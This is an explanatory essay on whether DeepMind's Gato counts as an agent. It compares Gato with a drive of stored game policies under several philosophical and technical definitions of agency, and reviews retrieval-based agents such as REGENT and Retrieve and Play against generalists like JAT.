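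Testing whether Gato uses separate routes for different games would require interfering with the network. Researchers could disable the parts that are most active during one Atari game and then measure play in another. If the second game were unaffected, and this held for most pairs of games, Gato would resemble a store of separate models. If skill at many games declined together, those games would be sharing parts of the network. JAT, the open model inspired by Gato, would be a natural candidate for this test.

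Sourbut also asked for many more held-out tasks, including some well outside the training data, and said that real success on those would substantially change his mind. The NitroGen team later ran tests with held-out games and found gains from pretraining. This partly meets his request, though the team used a different network and tested only on video games.

In DeepMind's early tests, prompting Gato with demonstrations of new tasks brought no significant gain. This is decent support for the claim that a prompt can select one of Gato's existing skills but not add a new one, although Gato's short context window could also explain the result.

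### Whether a new task needs a person

The claim that a person has to finetune Gato is correct for the system as DeepMind tested it. A reader of *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that a new task would mean retraining the whole network on all its tasks. Another reader answered that people can finetune the existing network, and can mix in some of the old recordings to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while a network learns new ones. This takes less work than retraining on every task.

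A stronger objection came up in a separate online discussion of Gato. One participant had argued that Gato only mimics, because it does not generate its own training data and its weights cannot change without such data. The participant contrasted it with Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Another participant replied that a system with fixed weights can still learn at run time. Language models such as GPT-3 could already pick up some tasks from examples in the prompt, and Gato had trained on Meta-World and Procgen, which reward a network for adapting to variations on a task. DeepMind had also given Gato a form of memory that carries information forward from earlier input at run time.

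If that is right, a network can improve at a new task without finetuning, which would make finetuning a poor test of whether a system can learn. The first participant answered that Gato's window holds only about a thousand tokens, so it would soon forget whatever it had learned this way. For Gato, the evidence favours the first participant, because early tests with prompts found no significant benefit. But the reply was right about networks with fixed weights in general. It is also consistent with the practitioner's wording, since learning within the context window could be one way to "do the equivalent" of finetuning.

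### De Freitas's reply that scale was what remained

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, responded to the console article on 14 May 2022 in a thread that The Next Web reprinted, writing, "It’s all about scale now! The Game is Over!" By scale he meant more than size, and his list of remaining work included safer and more efficient models, faster sampling, smarter memory, more kinds of input, innovative data, and learning from both recordings and live experience. He argued that solving these problems would deliver AGI and that "philosophy about symbols" would not help.

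Two items on that list are relevant to the drive argument. Better memory would allow longer demonstrations, so a prompt might teach Gato something new. Learning from live experience would let a network gather some of its own data, and Reed and colleagues had written that Gato could in principle be trained by reinforcement learning. The practitioner objected to Gato as a method in 2022, so de Freitas could be right about its successors without refuting that objection.

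The console article was sceptical and quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that Gato combined "moments of brilliance" with complete failures of understanding. Marcus thought AI would have to borrow more from how people reason and represent the physical world. His complaint is mostly about reliability, which doesn't bear much on whether Gato resembles a drive. A drive full of excellent models would be very reliable at the tasks it covered but would still have no model for a new task.

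Gato's results could not settle a forecast like de Freitas's. The most relevant evidence was that larger versions of Gato needed fewer episodes to adapt to new shapes in simulated stacking. That is encouraging, but stacking was a skill the network already had, so the result is little evidence about whether size would bring transfer between distant tasks. The practitioner was also making a forecast by doubting that training on everything would ever give people a reason to prefer that approach. "It's 2022," the practitioner remarked, and anything worth doing improves with scale. The important question was whether a larger Gato would beat the best alternative for the same money.

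Even if the practitioner is right that Gato is no more of an agent than the drive of stored models, we still need a reason to think that the drive contains no agents. Many of its files are policies trained with reinforcement learning to win games, and plenty of researchers would call each of those an agent. The practitioner's evidence is mostly about how well Gato handles new tasks and who has to do the finetuning, which are matters of generality and autonomy. Whether a fixed set of policies can act towards goals depends on how we define agency.

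## What definitions of agency say about a fixed set of policies

Suppose a drive contains game-playing policies and a script that picks one for each game. Someone then swaps the left and right buttons, so that each moves the player the opposite way. The opening screen stays the same, and no message announces the change. A person would lose a few points, notice, and start pressing the other button. Under some definitions of agency, but not others, whether the drive is an agent depends on how it responds to the swap.

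### What happens when the buttons change

For example, in a game where a paddle has to meet a falling ball, the script recognises the game and launches the usual policy, which sees only the current screen. When the ball is to the left of the paddle, the policy presses left, but the paddle moves right. The ball is now further to the left, so the policy keeps pressing left until the paddle hits the wall.

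A more elaborate script could monitor the score and try another file when the score drops. That would help only if another file happened to contain a policy that presses the buttons the other way round.

Gato has a little more information, because its context window holds the last few seconds of button presses and the screens that followed them. These would show that pressing left now has the effect of pressing right, but Gato probably wouldn't use that evidence. In the recordings it was trained to imitate, each button presumably had the same effect throughout a game, so imitating them didn't require checking what the buttons did. DeepMind's published experiments don't test this prediction.

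If the system includes Gato's training pipeline and the training of its experts, it can adapt to the altered game through the experts' trial-and-error learning. When the whole pipeline runs again on that game, a new Atari expert learns that pressing right earns points when the ball is on the left, and Gato learns to imitate that expert. Rerunning only the imitation stage would not change how Gato plays, because the old recordings still show an expert pressing left.

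### Sensing, acting and having an agenda

In the least demanding definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, an agent is anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that if the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, every program is an agent. The drive certainly is one, with or without the swap. Franklin and Graesser also report that Russell and Norvig offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization", so perhaps it is unfair to expect it to distinguish between systems.

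Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output normally has no effect on its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for somebody to call it again. A thermostat does qualify, which they accept as a risk of having a definition. The agenda can be a goal that a designer built in, and the ability to learn is optional.

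While it is playing a game, the drive passes too. Each button press changes the next screen, play continues over thousands of frames, and training has given it the goal of a high score. A captioning model stored on the same drive fails, because its caption for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. By the same reasoning, Gato is an agent when it plays Atari but not when it captions photographs. This fits Franklin and Graesser's view that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. On that view, a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.

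They also allow agents to contain subagents, such as a robot's separate control layers, each of which senses and acts continually. A policy on the drive might count as a subagent while it runs, but the other 599 are dormant, like the payroll program.

Swapping the buttons doesn't change any of these conclusions. The paddle still moves when the policy presses a button, and the policy still sees the result. The definition requires a system to pursue an agenda, but the system can do so very badly and still qualify.

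### Whether a goal is the best description

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, an observer takes the intentional stance by predicting something's behaviour as that of a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of his examples. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance clearly suits a game-playing computer. They add that it can suit even a purely reactive system, such as the part of AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a mechanical description, which is mostly a huge list of weights.

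The same reasoning supports calling the drive an agent. "It wants to win whichever game is running" is a short and useful description, and an observer can rely on it without knowing how many files the drive holds.

Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a history $h$ of inputs and outputs. A device explanation is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it, with some rate of mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand,

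$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{M_g(h)}{M_d(h) + M_g(h)}$$

where $M_g(h)$ is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over the possible goals, and $M_d(h)$ is their probability averaged over the possible devices.

They tested the formula on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was far more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another counted as an agent only if the explanations allowed for an occasional change of goal. That allowance matters for the drive, whose apparent goal changes whenever somebody starts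 a new game.

The swapped buttons can reverse the result. Reduce the paddle game to 25 presses on a controller with four buttons, with the ball on the left for 12 presses and on the right for 13. Consider one goal, catching the ball, and one family of devices, those that respond to each side with presses at some fixed frequencies. With the normal controls, every press is the best one. The formulas in *Agents and Devices* then give

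$$M_g = \frac{1}{26}, \qquad M_d = \frac{1}{455} \times \frac{1}{560} = \frac{1}{254{,}800}$$

so the agent explanation is 9,800 times as probable. The device explanation pays for not knowing in advance which button goes with which side.

After the swap, the policy presses the same buttons, so $M_d$ doesn't change. But every press is now a mistake, and an agent making a mistake could have pressed any of three wrong buttons. $M_g$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $3^{25}$, and the device explanation becomes about 86 million times as probable.

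An observer could still keep the agent explanation. If the list of goals includes missing the ball, the same presses are perfect play for that goal. Or the observer could say that the system wants to catch the ball and believes that left still means left. The system would have to hold that belief despite any amount of contrary evidence, so it is hard to attribute to a rational agent. The answer depends on which goals and beliefs the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they describe the probability as subjective.

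Their calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so the drive and Gato get the same score if they press the same buttons, however differently they are built.

### Whether different effects would change the policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects. On this definition, actual behaviour isn't enough to show that a system is an agent. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so look optimal for stopping water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

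Their main example is very close to the swapped buttons. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

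and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Now change the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four. The two probabilities trade places, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

Kenton and colleagues formalize this with a two-layer causal model. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that fixes how it depends on the others. These are, respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the location of the cheese. Roughly, a choice belongs to an agent if its decision rule responds to changes in the mechanisms of later variables, and this response disappears when the choice no longer has any effects. The second condition excludes systems that change for unrelated reasons. For example, if the paddle stopped affecting the ball, a player who cared only about the score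 would have no reason to work out which button was which.

The drive with an ordinary script fails the test, since it presses the same buttons after the swap. Gato with fixed weights also fails, unless its context window lets it adapt more than the evidence suggests. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement-learning policies once training ends, but they count the policy together with its training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition for what it calls functional agency, and says that AI researchers generally require much less of an agent than people who study human agency do.

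The definition applies only if the system is aware of the change, and Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to become aware through repeated trials. The definition doesn't specify how many trials a system should get. A person might need five seconds with the swapped controls, while DeepMind's procedure for training an Atari expert takes 200 million steps. Both adapt, so both pass a yes-or-no test, even though the difference in speed is much of what people notice when they call one player an agent and the other software.

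### Where the system ends

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Because it doesn't adapt, the thermostat alone isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

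If we count Gato's training as part of Gato, we should also count the training of everything on the drive as part of the drive. Both then adapt to the swapped buttons, and the drive does so in fewer steps, since its owners can retrain one expert, replace one file, and skip the imitation. If we leave training out of both, neither adapts. Under this definition, Gato has no advantage over the drive wherever we draw the boundary, as long as we draw it in the same place for both.

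The boundary of the system could be drawn widely enough to include DeepMind's staff, who chose the games, wrote the software and started the runs. A system that includes them will unsurprisingly respond to changes in the world, but the agency may simply be theirs. When the 2022 critics objected that a person has to finetune Gato, they were in effect drawing the boundary around the network alone. That makes sense for finding out what the network can do unaided, but less sense for predicting what a company's AI products will be aiming at next year, because retraining will help shape them.

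Whether the machine is an agent can also depend on where we draw the boundary inside it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same causal structure with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent in one drawing but not the other. Suppose the script that monitors the score drops one file after the swap and finds another that plays well. If we treat the running file as the policy, the policy changed because the effects of the buttons changed, so the drive is an agent. But if we treat the script and all its files as one policy that takes past scores as input, that policy never changed.

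### Learning as a search through a library

Abel and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, offer a definition of learning that makes the drive look much less peculiar. They use "agent" very loosely, for anything that chooses actions on the basis of its past experience, and prove that every agent "can be understood as searching over another set of agents". Choose a set of base agents $\Lambda_B$, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of possible histories of experience. A learning rule is then a function

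$$\sigma : \mathcal{H} \to \Lambda_B$$

that selects one base agent for each history. Learning consists of switching between base agents as experience comes in. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which restates these definitions, explains that an agent stops learning when it adopts one base behaviour permanently. A continual learner never does.

So any learner can be described as a library with a selector, and that description isn't by itself a criticism. When a neural network trains, its library contains every possible setting of its weights, and the training algorithm is the selector. If each of Gato's 1.18 billion weights takes up 16 bits, that library has about $2^{19{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ entries, compared with a few hundred files on the drive. The difference in size matters when the buttons are swapped, because some setting of the weights almost certainly plays the altered game well, but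 perhaps none of the files does.

The two selectors also differ in when they stop searching. A script that identifies the game and then uses one file throughout finishes its search before play begins, while a script that keeps monitoring the score continues searching during play, though it soon runs out of files to try. The search over Gato's weights ended when training did.

These verdicts also depend on what we put in the library. If we describe the whole drive, including the script that monitors the score, as a single base agent, it never switches and so never learns. Gato's context window could switch it from one policy to another while its weights stay fixed, if we describe it as a set of simple policies that each see one screen. Abel and colleagues' framework provides no rule for choosing between descriptions, so it can't settle whether Gato is an agent. But it makes the dispute more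 precise, because critics can specify which library they mean and whether anything in the system is still searching it.

### How the policy was trained

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) bases agency on how a system came to behave as it does. He holds that a system is an agent if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning, and if that learning is sensitive to instrumental value. Such learning uses information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and it promotes good results over a whole episode.

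Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's early Atari player DQN, shows what he has in mind. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it adjusts that estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that resulted, $a'$ is the best action available there, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. If an action earns nothing but leads somewhere valuable, its estimate goes up, and credit passes back step by step along the route to a reward. Swapping two buttons changes $s'$, so it changes what the system learns. The behaviour-cloning formula that trained Gato contains no such term. With the recordings fixed, the buttons could do anything and training would proceed identically.

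Butlin concludes that policies whose training has ended are still agents, because learning of the right kind explains what they do. He acknowledges that somebody could reasonably require a continuing capacity to learn, which would rule them out. In his view, networks trained to imitate a reinforcement learner aren't agents, even if they behave in the same way, because their own learning was never sensitive to the effects of their actions. Language models that have only learned to predict the next word don't count as agents either, for the similar reason that their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs.

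Butlin's account implies that the game-playing policies on the drive are agents, because reinforcement learning produced them. He doesn't discuss Gato, but his account also implies that it isn't an agent, since it learned by copying policies like these. DeepMind did filter the recordings by how well each episode went, so results had some influence on what Gato learned. But this was only through the choice of training data, and Butlin says that instrumental relationships which affect only the origin of the data don't count. If we include the training of the copied policies in the system, the whole pipeline satisfies his definition.

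This account separates the drive from Gato more clearly than the other accounts of agency considered here, and it favours the drive. It also implies that if imitation were good enough, an expert and its copy could press the same buttons in every situation, yet only the expert would be an agent. Butlin accepts this, and also says that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't immediately be an agent. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to doubt that agency depends so much on history.

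His later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), distinguishes grades of agency. Reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, while those that use a model of the environment to search ahead may be said to act for reasons.

### A table with an answer for everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that how two systems work inside can matter even if they behave in the same way and would go on doing so whatever happened to them. He was writing about intelligence, but the argument also applies to agency if acting towards a goal takes more than looking up a stored response.

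Block imagined a machine that converses by teletype for an hour. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second line. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one, and types its fourth. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, yet according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that no capacity for behaviour, however impressive, is enough for intelligence.

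Block extended the argument to sight. A being whose eyes delivered pictures made of black and white dots could receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list those too. We can therefore imagine a table that plays video games, with an entry for every possible history of screens and button presses. Such a table would pass the swapped-buttons test, because it includes histories in which the player pressed left and the paddle went right, and the stored response to those is to start pressing right. The test can therefore detect a policy that doesn't respond to the results of its actions, but not a table whose makers anticipated those results.

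Nobody could build such a table. Block works through an estimate of $10^{1500}$ strings for an hour's conversation, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A table for a game is no easier to build, because a single black-and-white picture of 80 by 64 dots has $2^{5120}$ possible versions, or about $10^{1541}$, and the table would need an entry for every sequence of such pictures.

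This doesn't answer Block, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, then an unintelligent thing with that capacity must be impossible in principle, and a shortage of particles doesn't make it impossible in principle. A defender of the definition might amend it to require sensible responses without an exponential growth in computation. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the amended definition refers to what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism* raises a different objection, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not its internal processing.

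No physical machine could store a lookup table with a response to every situation, so a machine that copes with a very wide range of new situations must be doing something other than looking answers up. Good performance on new tasks is therefore strong evidence about how a system works internally, though Block showed that it isn't proof.

The drive differs from Block's table because its script only looks up a game among a few hundred entries. The policy it launches is a neural network that, like Gato, computes a button press even for screens nobody has listed. Gato may be closer to another of Block's examples, a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant play is really theirs. Gato's play also derives from experts, but unlike the man, it has to choose its presses when they are absent. The further a new situation is from anything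 in the recordings, the less a good response can be credited to the experts.

### A model using tools in a loop

Software engineers have settled on a more practical usage. Willison (2025), who once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, adopts this one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) requests an action, such as running a program or searching the web, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's context. The loop repeats until a stopping condition is met. The goal may come from a user or from another model. *What is an agent?* gives nearly the same definition and adds that the model decides each step from the result of the last, so a task that needs no iteration doesn't need an agent. The usage isn't universal. In October 2025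 Willison noted that OpenAI was still describing an agent as a system that can work independently on a user's behalf.

The drive doesn't qualify, because it contains no language model that calls tools. If we replaced its script with a language model and offered the stored policies as tools, the model could launch one, read the score, and try another if the first did badly. That system would be an agent in the engineers' sense, although the stored policies would be as fixed as before. If the controller's buttons were swapped, the model might detect that the paddle was moving the wrong way and, if the harness let it remap the controller, swap them back. Gato's control loop is similar, since it sends button presses and receives screens, so whether Gato qualifies depends on whether a button press counts as using a tool.

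This definition doesn't describe what goes on inside the model. Willison himself says that people can form their own goals but AI agents, despite the name, can't.

The table below applies each definition to four systems. The pipeline includes the experts' trial-and-error training. Block's table is the version that covers every possible history of play. The row for Abel and colleagues concerns learning because they don't propose a test for agency.

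| Definition | Drive with a script | Gato, weights fixed | Gato with its pipeline | Block's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent while playing | Agent while playing, not while captioning | Agent while it runs | Agent while playing |
| Dennett | Agent, but a strained description after the swap | Same as the drive if it plays the same way | Agent | Agent |
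| Orseau and colleagues | Probably an agent; after the swap, depends on the goals considered | Same as the drive if it plays the same way | Probably an agent | Probably an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, unless the script's switching counts as a change of policy | Not an agent, unless it adapts in context | Agent | Depends on how one draws the causal model |
| Abel and colleagues | Learns only while the script keeps switching | No longer learning through its weights | Learns while training continues | Depends on the choice of base agents |
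| Butlin | Agent when it runs policies trained by reinforcement learning | Not an agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Willison | Not an agent, unless a language model does the selecting | Only if a button press counts as using a tool | Not an agent, unless a language model runs it | Not an agent |

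## Retrieve and Play, a lookup agent tested against trained generalists

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) ran something close to the thought experiment about the practitioner's drive full of models. In *REGENT*, they compared trained generalists with Retrieve and Play, an agent that has no policy network and simply looks up what an expert did in the most similar recorded situation.

Retrieve and Play stores recordings of the new task, unlike the drive, which held policies for old tasks. The practitioner assumed that a new task would require finetuning one of the files on the drive. Retrieve and Play shows how far a person can get by adding recordings without training anything.

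### Finding the nearest recorded state

The procedure is short:

1. Somebody supplies a few expert demonstrations of the new task. The software stores every state in them, along with the action the expert took there.
2. At each step, the software measures the distance from the current state to every stored state.
3. It takes the action stored with the nearest one.
4. The environment returns a new state, and the software goes back to step 2.

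Two numbers can describe each state in the earlier paddle game: how far the ball is to the right of the paddle, and how high it is. In this example, the recordings contain only three states.

| Stored state | Expert's press | Distance from (4, 4) | Distance from (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 6) | left | 8.25 | 6.32 |
| (1, 5) | none | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| (5, 3) | right | 1.41 | 3.16 |

With the ball at (4, 4), the nearest stored state is (5, 3), so the agent presses right. If this moves the paddle two units before the ball falls noticeably, the state becomes (2, 4). The nearest stored state is now (1, 5), where the expert did nothing, so the agent waits even though the ball is still two units away.

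For robot arms, the states are lists of sensor readings. For Atari, an image network trained on ordinary photographs turns the last four frames into 512 numbers. Retrieve and Play therefore uses some learning, but nobody trained any part of it to act.

Retrieve and Play also searches again at every step instead of replaying a fixed sequence of button presses. This gives it some chance to recover in the unseen Atari games, where the emulator ignored the agent's choice 5% of the time and repeated the previous press. Those repeats would put a fixed sequence out of step with the game.

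### REGENT adds a network to the lookup

REGENT, a "retrieval-augmented generalist agent", puts a transformer on top. At each step the software retrieves the 19 nearest recorded states with their actions and preceding rewards. The network receives all of these, nearest first, followed by the current state and the latest reward. REGENT then mixes the network's output with the action that plain lookup would take:

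$$\pi_{\text{REGENT}} = e^{-\lambda d}\,\pi_{\text{R\&P}} + \left(1 - e^{-\lambda d}\right)\pi_\theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{R\&P}}$ is the output of Retrieve and Play, $\pi_\theta$ is the network's output after rescaling to a valid action, and $\lambda$ is 10. The distance $d$ to the nearest stored state runs from 0 to 1 because the software divides it by a typical large distance for that task and caps the result at 1. The lookup term has all the weight when $d = 0$ and only half by $d \approx 0.07$. For button presses, the lookup term's probabilities also become more even as $d$ grows, until every button has the same probability at $d = 1$.

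In the paddle game, suppose the typical large distance is 10. At (2, 4) the nearest stored state is 1.41 away, so $d = 0.141$ and lookup gets about 24% of the weight. Lookup gives waiting a probability of 0.91. If the network gives pressing right 0.7 and waiting 0.2, the mixture gives them 0.54 and 0.37, so the network's top action is still the most likely.

During training, the network learns to predict the expert's actions in many environments from retrieved examples. This is meant to teach it to use such examples in general. Yet when Sridhar and colleagues removed the lookup term from the formula, REGENT performed no better than random play in unseen environments. They suspect that correcting a retrieved action is easier to learn than producing a whole action.

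They also prove a guarantee for tasks with a fixed set of buttons. For an episode of $H$ steps, REGENT falls short of the expert by at most

$$\min\left\{H,\; H^2\left(1 - e^{-\lambda d^I}\right)\right\}$$

where $d^I$ is the distance from the most isolated possible state to its nearest recording. More demonstrations shrink $d^I$, which fits the general improvement in the experiments. But with 100 steps, the second term is smaller than $H$ only if every possible state lies within about 0.001 of a recording, so for most real tasks the guarantee is close to empty.

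Neither agent would have an obvious way to handle the swapped buttons from the previous section. Retrieve and Play would keep choosing the recorded press. REGENT's input includes the latest reward but not the agent's recent presses, so it couldn't check what each button now does.

### The comparison with JAT

The main baseline was JAT, an open counterpart to Gato. Gallouédec and colleagues built it and released its training data, along with the expert policies that produced much of that data. JAT is less than a sixth of Gato's size. Like Gato, it learns by behaviour cloning, but it compresses each observation and the latest reward into a single vector instead of splitting the observation into many tokens.

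Sridhar and colleagues trained REGENT on 145 environments, with 100,000 recorded steps from each: 52 Atari games, 45 Meta-World tasks, 39 BabyAI tasks and nine simulated bodies in MuJoCo. They held out five Meta-World tasks, five Atari games and two MuJoCo bodies. REGENT has 138.6 million weights and JAT has 192.7 million. The team trained one JAT on REGENT's data and another on the full JAT dataset, which is five to ten times larger.

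For each held-out robot task, the agents could use 25, 50, 75 or 100 demonstrations. For Atari, they got three to 16 recorded games, totaling at least 10,000 to 25,000 steps. Retrieve and Play and REGENT searched these recordings. The team either finetuned JAT on them or placed retrieved pieces in JAT's context. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 1 is the expert.

| Agent | Five Meta-World tasks and three Atari games | Two MuJoCo bodies |
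|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and Play | 0.473 | 0.164 |
| REGENT | 0.602 | 0.008 |
| REGENT, finetuned | 0.633 | 0.171 |
| JAT, REGENT's data | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| The same, fully finetuned | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| The same, with retrieved examples in context | 0.165 | – |
| JAT, full data | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| The same, fully finetuned | 0.052 | 0.021 |
| The same, finetuning a small set of added weights | 0.143 | – |

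The plain JAT scores mean little, because those versions saw no demonstrations of the new task. But lookup also beat the finetuned versions in almost every comparison. The exception is hand-insert, a Meta-World task. There, the full-data JAT with a small set of added weights finetuned scored 0.29, 0.58 and 0.63 with 25, 50 and 75 demonstrations, while lookup scored 0.27, 0.54 and 0.56. With 100 demonstrations, lookup scored higher.

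REGENT outscored lookup in all five Meta-World tasks once it had 75 demonstrations. The largest gap was in hand-insert with 25 demonstrations, where REGENT scored 0.62 and lookup scored 0.27. REGENT's average margin across all amounts of data was roughly 0.17 in Meta-World but only 0.05 in the three Atari games. With the fewest demonstrations, lookup was slightly ahead in bin-picking and level with REGENT in Pong.

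On the two new MuJoCo bodies, REGENT without finetuning was close to random, and lookup was poor but clearly better. Finetuning took REGENT past lookup on the running half-cheetah, but lookup stayed ahead on the one-legged hopper. Averaging over all ten environments in the table shrinks REGENT's margin over lookup from 0.13 to about 0.07.

Every agent did poorly on some tasks. No agent scored above 0.10 on the Atari game Alien or above 0.30 on Pong. Space Invaders and Star Gunner have episodes about ten times as long as Pong's, and every method did so poorly on them that the team left them out of the main comparison. The first column therefore overstates the performance of all the agents that could use retrieval.

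A separate test on Procgen's arcade-style games compared Retrieve and Play with the multi-trajectory transformer (MTT), which has 310 million weights and reads whole demonstrations in its context. With four demonstrations, Retrieve and Play beat MTT's published scores in three of four unseen games, including Plunder (8.3 points to 2.5), and lost in Jumper (4.0 to 4.65). REGENT, here with 116 million weights, beat both in all four. MTT's creators had to stop each game after 200 steps to save memory, which probably lowered some of its scores.

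### How strong an opponent JAT was

The JAT that Sridhar and colleagues trained on the smaller dataset performed poorly even on its training tasks. It averaged 0.28 on the 45 Meta-World tasks in its training data, and scored 0.12 and 0.16 on Ant and Walker, two of the MuJoCo bodies it had trained on. *Vintix* (2025), which presents another agent trained across several domains, lists 0.88 and 0.95 for a JAT trained on the full dataset. The smaller-data JAT's failure on new tasks may therefore reflect poor training more than a limit of generalists.

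The finetuning also made only three passes over the demonstrations, at a tenth of the original learning rate, while Gato's ran for 10,000 steps. On hand-insert with 75 demonstrations, the full-data JAT scored only 0.06 after full finetuning, but 0.63 when a small set of added weights was trained instead. The finetuning method clearly mattered, so the low scores are poor evidence that finetuning a generalist is hopeless.

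### Tests against newer robot models

In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) later tested Retrieve and Play against stronger competitors on held-out tasks from Meta-World and LIBERO, another set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Unlike REGENT's Meta-World tests, these used camera images. Each method got one demonstration of the new task, either to consult or to finetune on. Of the methods tested, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5 are large pretrained robot models, and ContextFlow is a network trained to imitate whatever demonstration is in its context.

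| Method | LIBERO success (%) | Meta-World success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ContextFlow | 27.2 | 19.6 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, finetuned on the demonstration | 41.7 | 25.2 |
| GR00T N1.5, finetuned on the demonstration | 40.7 | 43.5 |
| Retrieve and Play | 41.8 | 38.1 |

Lookup remained competitive, but it no longer won everywhere. GR00T beat it on Meta-World. Skill from earlier training did transfer on the LIBERO tasks that test spatial arrangements, where $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 52.0% of the time without seeing the demonstration, compared with 28.0% for lookup.

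Xu and colleagues also set up three tasks that start from the same scene, which were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a cabinet, and putting it on a plate. Most of the methods had only the demonstration to identify the task. Lookup did the requested task in 48.3% of attempts, while ContextFlow did so in 4.4%, even though it also received a written instruction. In 87 of its 180 attempts, ContextFlow completed a task from its training instead. A library of old skills with a poor selector would fail in the same way. But ContextFlow had trained on only a handful of tasks, so broader training might well help.

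The same failure appears on a physical robot. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), a policy trained only to open a cabinet repeated that motion when asked to close the cabinet or place a bottle. Without any change to its weights, retrieved recordings of human hands doing the new tasks raised its success rate from 0% to 30% on closing the cabinet and from 10% to 80% on placing the bottle. Each figure comes from only ten attempts.

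Networks have since improved on REGENT's results. *Vintix II* (2026) reports an average score 8.2% higher than REGENT's on five unseen Meta-World tasks, using a prompt of up to 2,500 demonstration steps, far more than Gato's window could hold.

### What a margin over lookup measures

If plain lookup can do a new task from a set of demonstrations, a trained network's success with the same demonstrations is weak evidence of a general skill. Success on familiar tasks is even weaker evidence. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a lookup policy from 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations and ran it on the same tasks. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts, while the best of nine trained robot models reached 97.7%. When the researchers changed conditions such as the camera angle and the layout, lookup fell to 82.4% and the best model to 85.5%.

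Some trained networks may be doing a form of lookup internally. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a popular kind of robot policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. When they showed it pictures of a cat or a dog, it still produced a motion very close to one from its training. They expect this behaviour with small datasets but accept that much larger ones could lead to real generalisation.

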